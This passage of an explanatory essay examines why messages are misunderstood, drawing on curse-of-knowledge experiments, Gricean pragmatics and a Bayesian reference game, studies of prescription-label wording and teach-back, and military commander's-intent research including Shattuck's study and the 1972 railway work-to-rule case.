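Both explanations can be right. Mark's message and the goose idiom show that knowledge alone can mislead an onlooker. But an overhearer who has just heard someone stress the wrong word in the bicycle sentence has evidence that the delivery was bad, and may allow for it in a way the speaker doesn't.

### How well the findings hold up

Direct replications of the three experiments, successful or failed, are hard to find, and researchers have mostly run variations. In one, spouses said ambiguous phrases to each other and to strangers. Speakers were more confident that their spouses had understood, but spouses understood no better than strangers did, according to UChicago News' *Couples sometimes communicate no better than strangers, study finds*. Kenneth Savitsky, who led the work, found the same pattern among 60 students talking to friends. He thinks people stop taking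 another person's perspective because they are close to that person. If he is right, the woman who left her plants with a neighbour would have been more careful in a note to a stranger.

In *The extreme illusion of understanding* (Lau, Geipel and colleagues, 2022), Mandarin speakers overestimated how well Americans understood what they said in Mandarin, even when they knew that the Americans spoke no Chinese. The American listeners also thought they had understood much more than they had. *Can Italians Understand Spanish?* (2026) found that Italian listeners overestimated their understanding of a speaker's intent more when the speaker used Spanish than when the speaker used Northern Jiangsu Chinese, while Mandarin-speaking listeners showed the opposite pattern. Hearing a language that sounded partly familiar increased listeners' confidence more than their accuracy.

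Some evidence also comes from outside the laboratory. Chang, Arora and colleagues (2010), in *Interns Overestimate the Effectiveness of Their Hand-off Communication*, asked young doctors about patients they had just handed over to a colleague at the end of a shift. For 60% of the patients, the colleague had not picked up what the departing doctor considered the most important piece of information, although both doctors thought the handover had gone well.

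Keysar's group in Chicago took part in nearly all of these studies, so they are less independent than their number suggests. Work from elsewhere supports the curse of knowledge but suggests it is smaller. *Do Adults Show a Curse of Knowledge in False-Belief Reasoning?* retested a well-known experiment by Susan Birch and Paul Bloom. In their story, Vicki leaves her violin in a blue container, and while she is out someone moves it to a red one and puts the red container where the blue one stood. Readers then estimate where Vicki will look first. She can't know about the move, but in the original experiment readers who knew where the violin was overestimated the chance that she would look in the red container. The retest found a weaker effect. In *Lifting the curse of knowing*, readers with inside information estimated whether someone without it would see a remark as sarcastic, and feedback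 on their first estimates improved the later ones.

### What a sender's confidence is worth

Keysar and Henly also reported that speakers thought they had succeeded 46% of the time when the listener had misunderstood, and thought they had failed only 12% of the time when the listener had understood. These figures can be used to work out how much a speaker's confidence should count as evidence that the listener understood.

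Listeners understood 610 of every 1,000 sentences, and speakers were confident about 88% of those, or 537. Listeners misunderstood the other 390, and speakers were confident about 46% of those, or 179. A confident speaker was therefore right 537 times out of 716, or 75%. Listeners understood 61% of sentences overall, so a speaker's confidence adds only a little information about whether the listener understood.

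Speakers' doubts were more informative than their confidence. Speakers thought they had failed with the other 284 sentences, and they were right about 211 of them (74%), although listeners misunderstood only 39% of sentences overall. So a sender who suspects that a message was misunderstood should probably act on the suspicion, while a sender who feels sure has learned little from that feeling. The researchers chose these sentences because they were ambiguous. With ordinary sentences, a confident speaker would be right much more often, mainly because listeners would understand most of them whether or not the speaker was confident.

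### What listeners add

Ordinary sentences are also ambiguous, so we need to explain why people understand each other as often as they do. *Language users as problem solvers* (Keysar, 1998) quotes a recommendation letter saying that anybody who gets this fellow to work for him would be fortunate. The writer may be congratulating the next employer or warning him that the man is lazy.

In his classic paper *Logic and Conversation* (1975), the philosopher Paul Grice argued that people in a conversation follow a *cooperative principle*. They make their contributions fit the purpose of the talk and expect others to do the same. He divided the principle into four sets of maxims. Speakers should give as much information as the purpose requires and no more (*quantity*), say only what they believe and have evidence for (*quality*), be relevant (*relation*), and be clear, brief and orderly (*manner*).

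The principle lets a speaker convey more than the words mean. In one of Grice's examples, a man standing beside a car says he is out of petrol, and a passer-by tells him there is a garage round the corner. The passer-by hasn't said that the garage is open or that it has petrol to sell. But the remark would be pointless if the passer-by thought the garage was closed, so the driver concludes that he thinks it is open. Grice called such a conclusion an *implicature*. The woman's "Could you water the plants?" works in a similar way. It literally asks whether her neighbour is able to water plants, but any neighbour would understand it as a request.

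An employer can read the letter the same way. A writer who wanted to praise the man had many plainer sentences to choose from, and an employer who notices this may suspect that the writer avoided them for a reason.

### The reference game

Michael Frank and Noah Goodman expressed that kind of reasoning as arithmetic in *Predicting Pragmatic Reasoning in Language Games* (2012). A speaker and a listener both see a blue square, a blue circle and a green square. The speaker has one of these objects in mind and may say one word, either "blue", "green", "square" or "circle". Suppose all three objects are equally likely and the speaker says "blue".

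A literal listener who hears "blue" rules out the green square because it isn't blue. The word fits the two remaining objects equally well, so he gives each a 50% probability.

A listener who expects the speaker to be informative thinks about what she would have said in each case. Frank and Goodman assumed that a speaker uses only true words and prefers specific ones, so her chance of choosing a word is proportional to 1/*n*, where *n* is the number of objects the word fits. "Blue" and "square" fit two objects each and have a weight of 1/2, while "green" and "circle" fit one each and have a weight of 1.

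If she means the blue square, she can say "blue" or "square". The weights are equal, so she says each half the time. If she means the blue circle, she can say "blue", with weight 1/2, or "circle", with weight 1. Dividing each weight by their total of 3/2 gives probabilities of 1/3 for "blue" and 2/3 for "circle". The same calculation for the green square gives 1/3 for "square" and 2/3 for "green".

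| What the speaker means | "blue" | "green" | "square" | "circle" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blue square | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 | 0 |
| Blue circle | 1/3 | 0 | 0 | 2/3 |
| Green square | 0 | 2/3 | 1/3 | 0 |

The listener now reads down the column for "blue". By Bayes' rule, and with the objects equally likely beforehand,

P(blue square | "blue") = (1/2) / (1/2 + 1/3) = 3/5,

P(blue circle | "blue") = (1/3) / (1/2 + 1/3) = 2/5.

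He gives the blue square a 60% probability and the blue circle 40%, because she would probably have said "circle" if she had meant the circle.

He guesses better than the literal listener because he takes into account how she chooses words. If she always picked the most specific word, he could be certain that she meant the square, because she would never say "blue" for the circle.

A 60 to 40 preference is slight, and other factors can easily outweigh it. If the circle is one and a half times as likely to be mentioned in the first place, perhaps because it is the only round thing there, the speaker is equally likely to mean either object. Frank and Goodman allowed for this by measuring how noticeable people found each object. They then asked people online to bet on what a speaker meant, and the bets had a correlation of 0.99 with the model's predictions.

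That correlation is less impressive than it sounds, because a simpler model fits the data just as well. *Reevaluating pragmatic reasoning in language games* (Sikos, Venhuizen and colleagues, 2021) tested a model of a literal listener, who considers only what the word means and how noticeable each object is. In the paper's three experiments, speakers chose informative words, but listeners only rarely took that into account. The game therefore shows what a reasonable listener could infer, but people playing it once over the internet with a stranger often don't make that inference.

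### When the two sides have different alternatives in mind

The 60% also depends on both players having the same words and objects in mind. Suppose the speaker is learning English and doesn't know the word "circle". "Blue" is then the only true word she has for the blue circle, so she always uses it. She still says "blue" half the time when she means the blue square. The listener should now weigh 1/2 for the square against 1 for the circle, which gives the blue square a probability of 1/3 and the blue circle 2/3. A listener who assumes she knows "circle" will still favour the square. If he acts on that, he will be wrong every time she means the circle, and he will be right less often than if he had guessed at random.

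The speaker and listener may also see different objects. Suppose a box hides the blue circle from the speaker. She sees one blue thing, says "blue", and has good reason to think she has identified it exactly. The listener sees two blue things and still gives the circle a 40% probability. Newton's tappers and Kruger's e-mailers are in the speaker's position. Their messages identify one meaning among the alternatives they can see, so their confidence is justified given those alternatives.

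The argument over the missing word *mana* in the Treaty of Waitangi has the same form. A chief who reasoned like Frank and Goodman's listener would take *kāwanatanga* to mean something less than *mana*. But that inference is sound only if Williams was choosing between the two words that night.

### Checking along the way

Players in the reference game are allowed one word and get no reply. The tappers, the e-mailers and the speakers of ambiguous sentences got no reply either. In conversation, a listener who is unsure can say so, and the psychologist Herbert Clark made this central to his account of how people build common ground.

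Clark held that saying something is only half of a contribution to a conversation. After the speaker presents an utterance, speaker and listener work towards the shared belief that the listener has understood it well enough for their present purpose. He called this process *grounding*. What they establish becomes part of their common ground, which also includes what they can both see and what they can assume because they belong to the same community, such as a town or profession.

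In *Referring as a Collaborative Process* (1986), Herbert Clark and Deanna Wilkes-Gibbs had one person describe twelve abstract figures, made from geometric pieces, so that a partner who couldn't see her set could put his own in the same order. Each pair did this six times. The describer used about 41 words per figure in the first round and about 8 in the last. One figure started out as someone ice skating with two arms stuck out in front and ended up as "the ice skater", a name that would have been useless to a newcomer. Michael Schober and Clark later had other people do the same task while overhearing the whole exchange. These listeners matched the figures less accurately than the partner did, because they couldn't interrupt when something was unclear.

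In *Mechanisms of alignment*, Gandolfi, Pickering and Garrod (2022) propose that people check understanding by predicting what the other person will say, comparing the prediction with what they hear, and commenting when the two don't match. In one recorded conversation, a woman mentions that she has an evening class. Her friend asks, "On Mondays?" She corrects him to Wednesdays, and he repeats "Wednesday". His guess exposed his mistake about the day, so they could fix it without either of them having to reason about what the other was thinking.

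A good comment also shows where the trouble is. A speaker who hears "who?" knows that the listener has lost track of a person, while one who hears "huh?" knows only that something went wrong in what she just said. Speakers correct many of their own errors before anyone asks, which takes fewer turns. Gandolfi and colleagues add that people need more of this checking for abstract ideas. Two people can agree on what a lamp is by looking at it, but they have to compare and negotiate what each means by "freedom", and presumably by "governorship" too.

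Checking can fail because some comments only report what the listener believes. In another of their examples, a man says "Mhm" to show that he is following while his friend explains a complicated point about the scientific method, and the friend carries on. But listeners overestimate their own understanding too, as the Italians did with Spanish, and a listener who has misunderstood without noticing will say "Mhm" just as readily. "Wednesday" is a better answer because the woman can compare it with the day she had in mind. For the same reason, a nurse learns more by asking a patient to repeat an instruction in his own words than by asking whether he has understood.

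## A dosage instruction on a medicine bottle

A patient can repeat a dosage instruction correctly and still take the wrong number of pills. Terry Davis, a health literacy researcher at Louisiana State University, and her colleagues documented this in *Literacy and misunderstanding prescription drug labels* (2006). Most of the weakest readers in their study could state the instruction "Take two tablets by mouth twice daily", but only about a third could show how many tablets to take each day.

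### Stating the dose and counting it out

Davis's team interviewed 395 English-speaking adults in the waiting rooms of clinics in Louisiana, Illinois and Michigan. The clinics served mostly people on low incomes, according to Patient Care's *Drug Labels Spell Trouble for Patients*. The interviewers showed each patient five labelled bottles and asked, "How would you take this medicine?" Three doctors marked the answers. The label with the instruction to take two tablets twice daily was for guaifenesin, a cough medicine. For that label, the interviewers also used candy pills to test whether patients could count out a day's dose. The interviewers measured literacy by having patients read 66 medical words aloud.

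| Reading level | Stated the instruction correctly | Counted out the right number |
|---|---|---|
| Adequate (ninth grade and above) | 89.4% | 80% |
| Marginal (seventh to eighth grade) | 84.1% | 63% |
| Low (sixth grade and below) | 70.7% | 34.7% |

MDedge's *Literacy Affects Drug Label Reading* reports 75 people in the low-literacy group, so 53 of them stated the instruction correctly and 26 counted out the right number of pills. At least 27 people therefore gave an answer the doctors accepted but failed to count out four pills, and a nurse who had only listened to them would have thought they understood.

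Most of those who miscounted thought the answer was two pills a day. Michael Wolf, one of Davis's co-authors, told Patient Care that these patients could add two and two, and blamed the "awkward wording". "Two" and "twice" are so alike that a reader can take them to mean the same thing. In *The impact of textual elements on the comprehensibility of drug label instructions*, a systematic review of 28 studies, Maghroudi, van Hooijdonk and colleagues (2021) write that readers commonly take the instruction to mean one pill twice a day, ignoring the number of pills per dose.

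Patients misunderstood the other labels too. Doctors marked 374 of the 1,975 answers wrong, or 19%, and nearly half of the patients misunderstood at least one label. Some parents would have given a child a tablespoon of antibiotic instead of a teaspoon, three times the dose. Even among the best readers, 27% got "Take one tablet by mouth twice daily for seven days" wrong. These patients were poorer than average, but NEJM Clinician notes that their reading levels were close to those of the US population. Educated people make fewer errors. In *Health Literacy Level and Comprehension of Prescription and Nonprescription Drug Information*, 71% of the participants had been to college, and they misunderstood about 9% of the prescription instructions and pictograms.

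### What the reader has to work out

A patient who notices that the label contains two numbers can multiply them to get the total of four tablets, but the label gives no spacing between doses. Someone who takes two tablets at eight in the morning and two more at ten has followed the instruction, and so has someone who waits until eight in the evening for the second dose.

"Daily" is also unclear. A patient who collects a new medicine at six in the evening doesn't know whether to fit in both doses before midnight. Hardly anyone would do this, but a patient who counts by the calendar could take two tablets at each of four times: nine and eleven on Monday night, and one and three on Tuesday morning. He would swallow eight tablets in six hours without breaking the rule on either day.

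Patients interpret dosage instructions differently when the label doesn't say what time to take the medicine. In *How Is It to Live with Diabetes Mellitus?*, an interview study, one patient with tablets marked "two times a day" took them after morning tea and again after eating in the afternoon. Another assumed that twice daily meant morning and evening, and complained that the packages never gave the hours.

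The doctor may have had particular hours in mind. But prescriptions are usually written in shorthand, often Latin, and the wording on the bottle depends on how the pharmacist interprets it, according to the American College of Physicians Foundation's *Improving Prescription Drug Container Labeling in the United States* (2007). The usual abbreviation for twice a day, *b.i.d.*, doesn't specify hours, so a pharmacist who adds "morning and evening" is either guessing or using what she knows about the drug.

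Some labels give the spacing instead, as in "every 8 hours", and studies have produced conflicting results on whether that helps. In one study that Maghroudi and colleagues review, patients misread 55 of 71 prescriptions with hourly intervals but only 4 of 429 with a number of times per day. In another, people did better with "every 8 hours" than with "3 times daily". The questions used may explain the difference. Researchers in the first study asked how many times a day to take the medicine, which patients can read directly from "3 times daily" but must calculate from "every 8 hours". Those in the other study asked people how they would take the drug, so answers could also be judged on spacing.

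Inconsistent wording can also lead people who take several medicines to spread their doses over more times of day than necessary. In another study from the review, 464 adults planned a day's doses from seven bottles. Only 15% used four or fewer times of day, and 29% used seven or more. When one label said "every 12 hours" and another said "twice daily", 79% didn't schedule the two drugs together, although they could have.

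### Morning and evening

Davis and her colleagues tested more explicit wording in a follow-up study (2009). At clinics in Shreveport, Chicago and New York, 359 adults each looked at ten bottles and explained how they would take the medicine. A panel marked the answers without knowing who had given them. Three of the labels gave the same daily dose of glyburide, a diabetes drug, in different words.

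| Wording | Adequate literacy | Marginal | Low |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Take two tablets by mouth twice daily" | 71% | 57% | 33% |
| "Take 2 pills in the morning and 2 pills in the evening" | 92% | 88% | 76% |
| The same two doses, but with the hours given as 8 a.m. and 6 p.m. | 90% | 86% | 76% |

Naming the parts of the day helped everyone, especially the weakest readers. The difference between the highest and lowest groups fell from 38 percentage points to 16. The new wording still omits the daily total, but the patient no longer needs it, because he can take two pills in the morning without thinking about the evening.

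The test measured only what patients said, though, which in 2006 had made them look more competent than they were. The researchers also changed "two" to "2" and "tablets" to "pills", so the times may not account for all of the improvement. Only 33% of the low-literacy group explained the old wording correctly, compared with 71% in 2006. The interviewers asked the same question as in 2006, so the panel may have marked more strictly, or the 55 people in this group may have been weaker readers.

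Wolf, Davis and colleagues (2011), in *Effect of Standardized, Patient-Centered Label Instructions to Improve Comprehension of Prescription Drug Use*, assigned each of 500 patients to one of three types of label, so that nobody could learn from comparing them. One group got the usual instructions, which gave the number of times per day to take the medicine. Another got explicit instructions based on morning, noon, evening and bedtime, and a third got those instructions with a picture of the schedule. Patients were 1.33 times as likely to interpret the explicit instructions correctly as the usual ones. Adding the picture to the explicit instructions made a correct interpretation about 7% less likely.

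Pictures can help with other messages. In a study of warnings about birth defects, 94% of pregnant or breastfeeding women understood simplified text with an icon, 79% understood the simplified text alone, and 76% understood the standard warning. An icon can reinforce a single idea like "don't take this if you are pregnant", but a picture of a schedule may give the patient a second set of instructions to match against the written ones.

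Maghroudi and colleagues found seven studies of changes to label text. Four found better comprehension and three found no effect. One of those three compared "every 12 hours" with "at 7 am and 7 pm" on a child's liquid medicine, and about 37% of the women who read each version described the dosing correctly. "Every 12 hours" already gives the spacing, so the clock times may have added little. A trial with 76 hospital patients found slightly higher scores for explicit labels, but the difference could easily have been due to chance. Most of the redesigned labels changed several things at once, so the reviewers couldn't determine how much each change contributed.

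### Whether patients then take the medicine properly

Patients who misunderstand a label presumably take some doses wrongly, but AHRQ PSNet's *Literacy and misunderstanding prescription drug labels* (2011) notes that the 2006 study didn't measure this. Dr. Dean Schillinger pointed out in an accompanying editorial that patients who misunderstood their own labels for warfarin, a blood thinner, were more likely to have unsafe results from it. That is only a correlation, and people who struggle with labels may have other difficulties that affect their treatment.

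Wolf's group tested the effect in *A Patient-Centered Prescription Drug Label to Promote Appropriate Medication Use and Adherence* (2016). They randomly assigned 845 patients with diabetes or high blood pressure to receive their own medicines with either standard labels or labels organised by time of day. After nine months, 85.9% of patients with the new labels could correctly report how many pills they took and when, compared with 77.4% of those with standard labels. Overall, however, the new labels did not improve adherence, which the researchers measured by counting leftover pills and asking about missed or incorrect doses.

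Adherence did improve among patients with limited literacy. Their odds of taking the medicine as prescribed were about five times higher with the new label, but the confidence interval runs from 1.15 to 22, so the true effect could be small. Patients who took medicines at least twice a day also benefited. Both results make sense, because these patients are the most likely to misunderstand instructions. The trial was also unblinded, as Smieliauskas (2016) notes in *Capsule Commentary on Wolf et al., A Patient-Centered Prescription Drug Label*, and this could have affected what patients reported.

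The University of Georgia reports a larger improvement, though from a weaker study. After a label redesign, the share of people with asthma who took their medicine as instructed rose from just over a third to 65%. Drug Topics' *Can Patient-Centered Prescription Labels Increase Medication Adherence?* covers what appears to be the same research and notes that it had no control group. Adherence improved most among patients who had taken the least medicine beforehand. Some of them would probably have improved anyway, because people tend to do better after an unusually bad period.

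A clearer label can prevent only mistakes caused by misunderstanding. Patients also forget doses, run out of money or stop because of side effects, just as the neighbour missed Friday's watering because he worked late.

### Asking the patient to show it

Clinicians can check understanding with *teach-back*. They explain an instruction, then ask the patient to show what he will do or say it in his own words. If he gets it wrong, they correct him and ask again. Armies do something similar when officers brief a plan back to their commander.

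Schillinger's earlier *Closing the Loop* (2003) measured how often doctors do this, using recordings of 74 diabetes patients with low health literacy talking to their doctors. The doctors introduced something new in 61 visits but checked whether the patient remembered or understood it in only 12 of them. Patients whose doctors checked had about nine times the odds of better-than-average blood sugar control. But the confidence interval runs from 1.1 to 75, and doctors who check may also be more careful in other ways. In a 2016 review of teach-back for people with chronic diseases, Ha Dinh and colleagues found mostly positive effects, though not always statistically significant ones. So there are good reasons to check understanding, but the evidence that it improves patients' health is weaker.

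How the clinician asks also matters. Asking patients to repeat the instruction would have missed the 27 patients in Davis's study. Having them count out candy pills would have identified those patients, but not someone who counts four correctly and plans to take them all at breakfast. *Development of Comprehensible Prescription Label Instructions* (Maghroudi, van Hooijdonk and colleagues, 2020) describes a Dutch project that used a better test, in which patients placed candy on a time schedule to show how much they would take and when.

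A patient who does this perfectly at the pharmacy still has to remember it at home. People forget or misremember 40% to 80% of what they hear in a consultation, according to the 2021 review, and then they have only the label to go by.

### What explicit times cost

In the Dutch project's background research, about a quarter of the 100 most common dosage instructions prescribed several doses a day without specifying any times. Rewriting them all as "morning and evening" would help many patients, but it doesn't fit everyone's day. A nurse on night shifts may get up at four in the afternoon and not know whether "morning" means the time on the clock or the time she wakes. Tying doses to meals has the same problem for people who skip meals. A comprehension test doesn't measure this difficulty, since a patient could explain the label perfectly and still find it hard to carry out.

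Explicit times can also remove freedom that the doctor meant to leave. How much freedom is safe depends partly on how fast the body clears the drug. Suppose a patient takes his two daily doses at noon and 4 p.m., leaving 20 hours before the next dose. If the body clears half of the drug every six hours, about 10% of a dose remains after 20 hours, compared with 25% after the 12 hours between evenly spaced doses. If it clears half every two days, about 75% remains after 20 hours and 84% after 12, so the uneven spacing matters much less.

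A doctor who prescribes the slower drug may write "twice daily" because almost any two times will do. If the pharmacist prints "8 a.m. and 8 p.m.", a patient who wakes at ten can't tell whether the delay matters and may even skip the dose. Like Jakobson's Russian translator, who had to specify the worker's sex, the pharmacist has added a detail the original left out, and a reader of the label can't tell that the pharmacist chose the hours.

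She could instead print "2 pills when you get up and 2 pills about 12 hours later". This would suit the night nurse and keep the doses apart, but the patient would have to do arithmetic again. For painkillers taken as needed, a label design called Take-Wait-Stop sets limits without fixing any hours: take 1 or 2 pills, wait 4 hours before taking more, and stop at 6 pills in 24 hours. The 2021 review describes a test with 87 adults in which 14% of those with this label went over the daily limit, compared with 32% of those with a standard one. But about a fifth of each group took the next dose too soon.

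## A military order and the purpose behind it

A military order has to work in conditions that an enemy is trying to change. Suppose a captain is ordered to hold a bridge. While his company digs in, he sees an enemy column heading for a ford three kilometres upstream. If his commander wants to stop the enemy crossing the river, he should probably send men to the ford. If she wants to bring her supply trucks over the bridge that night, he should stay. The order fits both purposes, and he may not be able to reach her to ask.

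Armies therefore add a short statement of purpose, called the *commander's intent*, to an order. Despite its name, the statement is part of the specification, because the captain still has to interpret its words. He needs it most when the rest of the order no longer fits the situation.

### Why officers explain the purpose

The U.S. Marine Corps' doctrine manual *Command and Control* (1996) splits every mission into a task (the action to take) and an intent (the result the action should bring about). The intent takpriority because events can make a task pointless while the reason for it still holds. The manual illustrates this with a story about Captain Takashima, whose battalion has fixed objectives for an offensive. A helicopter pilot lands and reports an enemy armoured column six or seven kilometres away, on ground that planners had considered impassable. The objectives no longer make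 sense, but Takashima knows the operation is meant to find and destroy the main enemy force, so he decides to ask for the whole battalion to turn and attack the column.

The Prussian army developed this way of commanding, called *Auftragstaktik* (roughly "mission tactics"), in the early nineteenth century in response to Napoleon. Lawrence Shattuck, an army officer who taught at West Point, describes it in *Communicating Intent and Imparting Presence* (2000) as a social norm rather than a procedure. Commanders knew their subordinates well, expected them to use their own judgement when a situation was unclear, and supported them if they acted in good faith. The US Army added commander's intent to its main field manual in 1982, after events such as the failed hostage rescue in Iran suggested that officers on the scene needed more authority. Shattuck complains that the 1993 edition kept the written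 statement of intent but left out the trust and personal knowledge.

American generals had given orders of this kind much earlier. In April 1864 Ulysses Grant told William Sherman to break up the Confederate army under Johnston and get as far into enemy country as he could. *Tactics 101* (Baillergeon and Sutherland, 2008) quotes his promise to leave Sherman "free to execute it in your own way". Grant also asked to see Sherman's plan as early as possible. Armies now call this kind of check a *backbrief*, in which the subordinate explains to the commander how he means to carry out the order.

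### Thirty-two broken plans

Shattuck tested how well statements of intent work in four US Army battalions. Each battalion commander and his staff had a week to turn a brigade order into a battalion order that included a statement of intent. The four company commanders in each battalion then had a week to write their own orders and brief them back. The battalion commanders knew the study was about intent, but the company commanders thought they were practising writing orders.

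An investigator read all the orders and wrote two situation reports for each battalion, each describing events that departed from the plan. In one report, the companies couldn't complete their task but could still achieve what the battalion commander wanted. In the other, they succeeded so easily that they had to decide what to do next. Shattuck considered the statements of intent informative enough to guide a decision in both cases. Each battalion commander said how he expected his company commanders to respond. The company commanders then thought aloud on video about what they would do. The battalion commander watched the recordings and judged whether each response matched his intent.

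Sixteen company commanders each responded to two reports, giving 32 episodes. The battalion commanders accepted 17 of the responses (53%), but Shattuck thought six of those shouldn't count. In three, the company commander had made the expected decision only because he misinterpreted the information. In the other three, the decision differed substantially from the expected one, but the battalion commander accepted it because the company commander was "thinking along the right lines". Excluding these six leaves 11 matches (34%).

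The officers who matched their commander's intent started by working out where the friendly and enemy forces were. They referred to the statement of intent and the procedures in the battalion order, and recognised that they had to coordinate with neighbouring units before acting. The others generally didn't refer to the statement. One wanted to move his company when there wasn't enough time, so the enemy would have attacked its flank on the way. A few wouldn't act without more information, and some failed to use information they already had about enemy units. Others stuck to their assigned mission even though an unexpected event nearby was endangering the whole operation. In some cases, the battalion and company commanders defined a technical term such as "delay" differently.

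### How far the figures go

Disagreement about the meaning of "delay" is clearly a failure of communication, but the officer who misjudged how long a move would take may have understood exactly what his commander wanted. The defence researcher Keith Stewart makes the general point, in his chapter of Stouffer and Farley's *Command Intent* (2008), that neither a good plan nor a bad one proves whether an officer understood the intent.

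Stewart also questions the scoring. The battalion commanders seem to have judged whether each response matched the one they expected, although an officer can often serve the same purpose in several ways. The three who were thinking along the right lines may have been acting within their commander's intent, and so may some of the 15 whose responses the commanders rejected. Counting those three as matches, but not the coincidences, gives 14 out of 32, or 44%. Shattuck's stricter count makes sense if the aim is for subordinates to decide as the commander would, which makes them easier to coordinate. Stewart thinks that aim risks suppressing their creativity.

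The sample is small, too. If the 32 episodes were independent, 11 matches would be compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 20% to 52%. They weren't independent, because each officer supplied two episodes and each battalion order affected eight, so one badly written order could have lowered the number of matches considerably. The study is good evidence that mismatches can be common even in trained units that have had time to prepare, but it doesn't show how common they are across an army.

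The company commanders had worked for their battalion commanders for between a week and 21 months, and Shattuck found no sign that longer service helped. This is plausible, because spouses understood each other's ambiguous phrases no better than strangers did. But with only 16 officers, a correlation would have to reach about 0.5 to be distinguishable from chance, so the study could easily have missed a modest benefit.

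### What a backbrief leaves out

All 16 company commanders had already briefed their orders back, so their superiors could have corrected any misunderstandings. A backbrief resembles the teach-back that clinicians use with patients, and it is much more likely to reveal that a captain has the wrong bridge or the wrong hour than that he has the wrong purpose. The captain at the bridge might propose to put two platoons on the near bank and keep one in reserve, whichever purpose he had in mind. His commander would approve the plan, and neither would discover the disagreement until the enemy column turned towards the ford.

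As Shattuck points out, nobody needs the statement of intent while the battle follows the plan. A subordinate turns to it when the plan fails, and by then the conditions the commander had in mind when she wrote it have changed too. In *Communication Of Intent in Military Command and Control Systems*, an account of the same study, Shattuck and Woods (2000) therefore recommend testing a subordinate's understanding with hypothetical situations. The captain's answer to "What will you do if they go for the ford?" would immediately show how the captain understands the purpose.

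A hypothetical question helps only if the competing purposes call for different actions. Asking the captain what he would do in heavy rain might reveal nothing, since he might stay at the bridge under either purpose. To ask about the ford, the commander has to think of it first, and then she can add a sentence about it to her order instead. The best reason to ask is that the captain's answer may expose a wrong assumption that would also mislead him in situations she hasn't thought of.

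### Detail and latitude

The 1993 field manual called for a concise statement of the purpose and the desired end state because long descriptions tend to inhibit subordinates' initiative. Commanders who worry about misunderstandings may still want to write more. The psychologist Gary Klein found that 97 statements of intent ranged from 21 to 484 words.

Shattuck reproduces a statement of intent, more than 200 words long, by a brigade commander at a training centre in California who took pride in writing clear statements. It starts with the purpose, which is to protect the rear of the corps and the build-up of the forces that will follow, and finishes with the end state. Most of the text in between describes the method, including which unit should secure Hill 780, which route that unit should block, and where artillery, aircraft and mines should force the enemy to go. A battalion commander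 who couldn't take Hill 780 would have failed to achieve the "intent", even if he found another way to protect the corps.

The brigade commander was partly doing what the army had taught him. According to Shattuck and Woods, officers learned to include purpose, method and end state in their statements of intent. Shattuck and Woods compare the method section to a single route across a map, which does not help someone who finds it blocked. They prefer a statement that marks out an area of acceptable solutions and lets the subordinate find his own way through it.

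At a later briefing, one of the battalion commanders asked the same brigade commander to clarify his unit's mission. The brigade commander, somewhat frustrated, told him to take care of one task, because otherwise another task force "will not be able to get through". Shattuck thinks this was arguably much clearer than the written statement of intent. The battalion commander now knew his priority and the reason for it, so he could judge whether some other action would also let the task force through. But the reply could be short because both men already knew the plan, and an outsider would have learned little from it.

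Shattuck and Woods support giving subordinates latitude with an argument from W. Ross Ashby, a founder of cybernetics, the study of control in machines and organisms. Suppose the enemy has ten possible moves, and each leads to a different outcome if the company commander always responds the same way. With two permitted responses, he can at best reduce the ten outcomes to five, and he may need ten responses to secure the same good outcome every time. The argument leaves out neighbouring companies, however. If four companies can each choose from ten responses, there are 10,000 combinations, and in many of them two companies will go after the same hill or leave a gap between them.

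The Israeli general Moshe Dayan gave his commanders this kind of freedom in the Sinai campaign of 1956. He assigned each unit a target and a route, gave it 48 hours to reach the Suez Canal, and told its commander not to ask for more men or vehicles. That left him with almost no influence over the battle. At one point, one brigade watched while two others fought to capture an objective. Dayan wrote afterwards that his army's "capacity for misadventure" had been limitless.

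Civilian operators make both kinds of mistake. Shattuck and Woods cite research on nuclear power plants in which some operators kept following a procedure after conditions had changed, while others improvised without the knowledge they needed. In another study they cite, a computer program guided technicians through problems, and the correct solution departed from the planned steps in 78% of cases. The Marine Corps compromises by prescribing the method only where units need to coordinate and can't do so any other way. The commander at the river might set the hour when her trucks will cross, because other units depend on it, but let the captain decide where to put his platoons.

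### Working to rule

Giving people latitude works only if they want the commander to succeed. In a *work-to-rule*, employees pressure their employer by following written rules so literally that output falls.

British railway workers did this in 1972. According to a summary of the case *Secretary of State for Employment v ASLEF (No 2)*, their unions told them to work to rule and refuse overtime, Sunday and rest-day work in order to bring the system to a halt. Workers took some requirements in the rule book unreasonably literally, such as the requirement to satisfy themselves that the engine was in order. A quick look at the gauges might be enough for a driver to do this, but he could also inspect every part he can reach while the passengers wait.

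However, the workers didn't follow every rule in the book. They ignored one that required them to make every effort to help the trains run and to prevent avoidable delay. That rule in effect stated the railway's intent, but having it in writing made no difference because the workers wanted to stop the trains. It is also unclear from this case how much of the disruption came from literal reading, since refusing overtime would have reduced the service anyway.

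The Court of Appeal held that the rules were guides to how employees should work and that employees should interpret them reasonably. Brightmine's *Secretary of State for Employment v ASLEF (No 2)* (1972) summarises the decision as holding that employees breach their contract if they interpret the rules unreasonably to disrupt the business. The ABA Journal's *August 5, 1981* reports that American air traffic controllers had used the same tactic in July 1968, when they slowed traffic by adhering rigidly to archaic procedures and called it Operation Air Safety.

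The officers in Shattuck's study who stuck to their assigned mission had no such motive. They needed to treat the order as evidence of what their commander wanted, which is how some developers now ask coding agents to treat instructions. Training can teach officers to do that, but it would not have changed the drivers' minds about stopping the trains.

### Training officers to interpret intent

Shattuck thought army schools had neglected interpretation, since students practised writing statements of intent but had virtually no opportunity to practise acting on someone else's. He proposed using his experiment as a training exercise, in which a commander and his subordinates would respond to the same broken plans on video and then compare their reasoning. All four battalion commanders in the study said they found it worthwhile, although that doesn't show whether their units improved.

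Stewart reviews later experiments that suggest some difficulties with such training. In an Australian exercise, three subordinate commanders largely agreed on how to respond to a situation, but their superior disagreed. Officers who check their interpretation only with colleagues of the same rank could therefore become more confident in a mistake.

In a multinational exercise, more than 100 participants judged whether statements about the commander's intent were true or false. One analysis found that they were right about 70% of the time and did not improve over the four days of testing. Teams that worked closely with the commander did better, mainly because they were better at recognising false statements. Perhaps they had learned what he didn't want, which commanders seldom write down. Participants in non-English-speaking countries did worse but were just as confident.

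Better communication tools don't necessarily help either. In an experiment by American and Singaporean researchers, teams with advanced tools were worse at telling true statements from false ones than teams with basic tools, although the researchers had expected the opposite.

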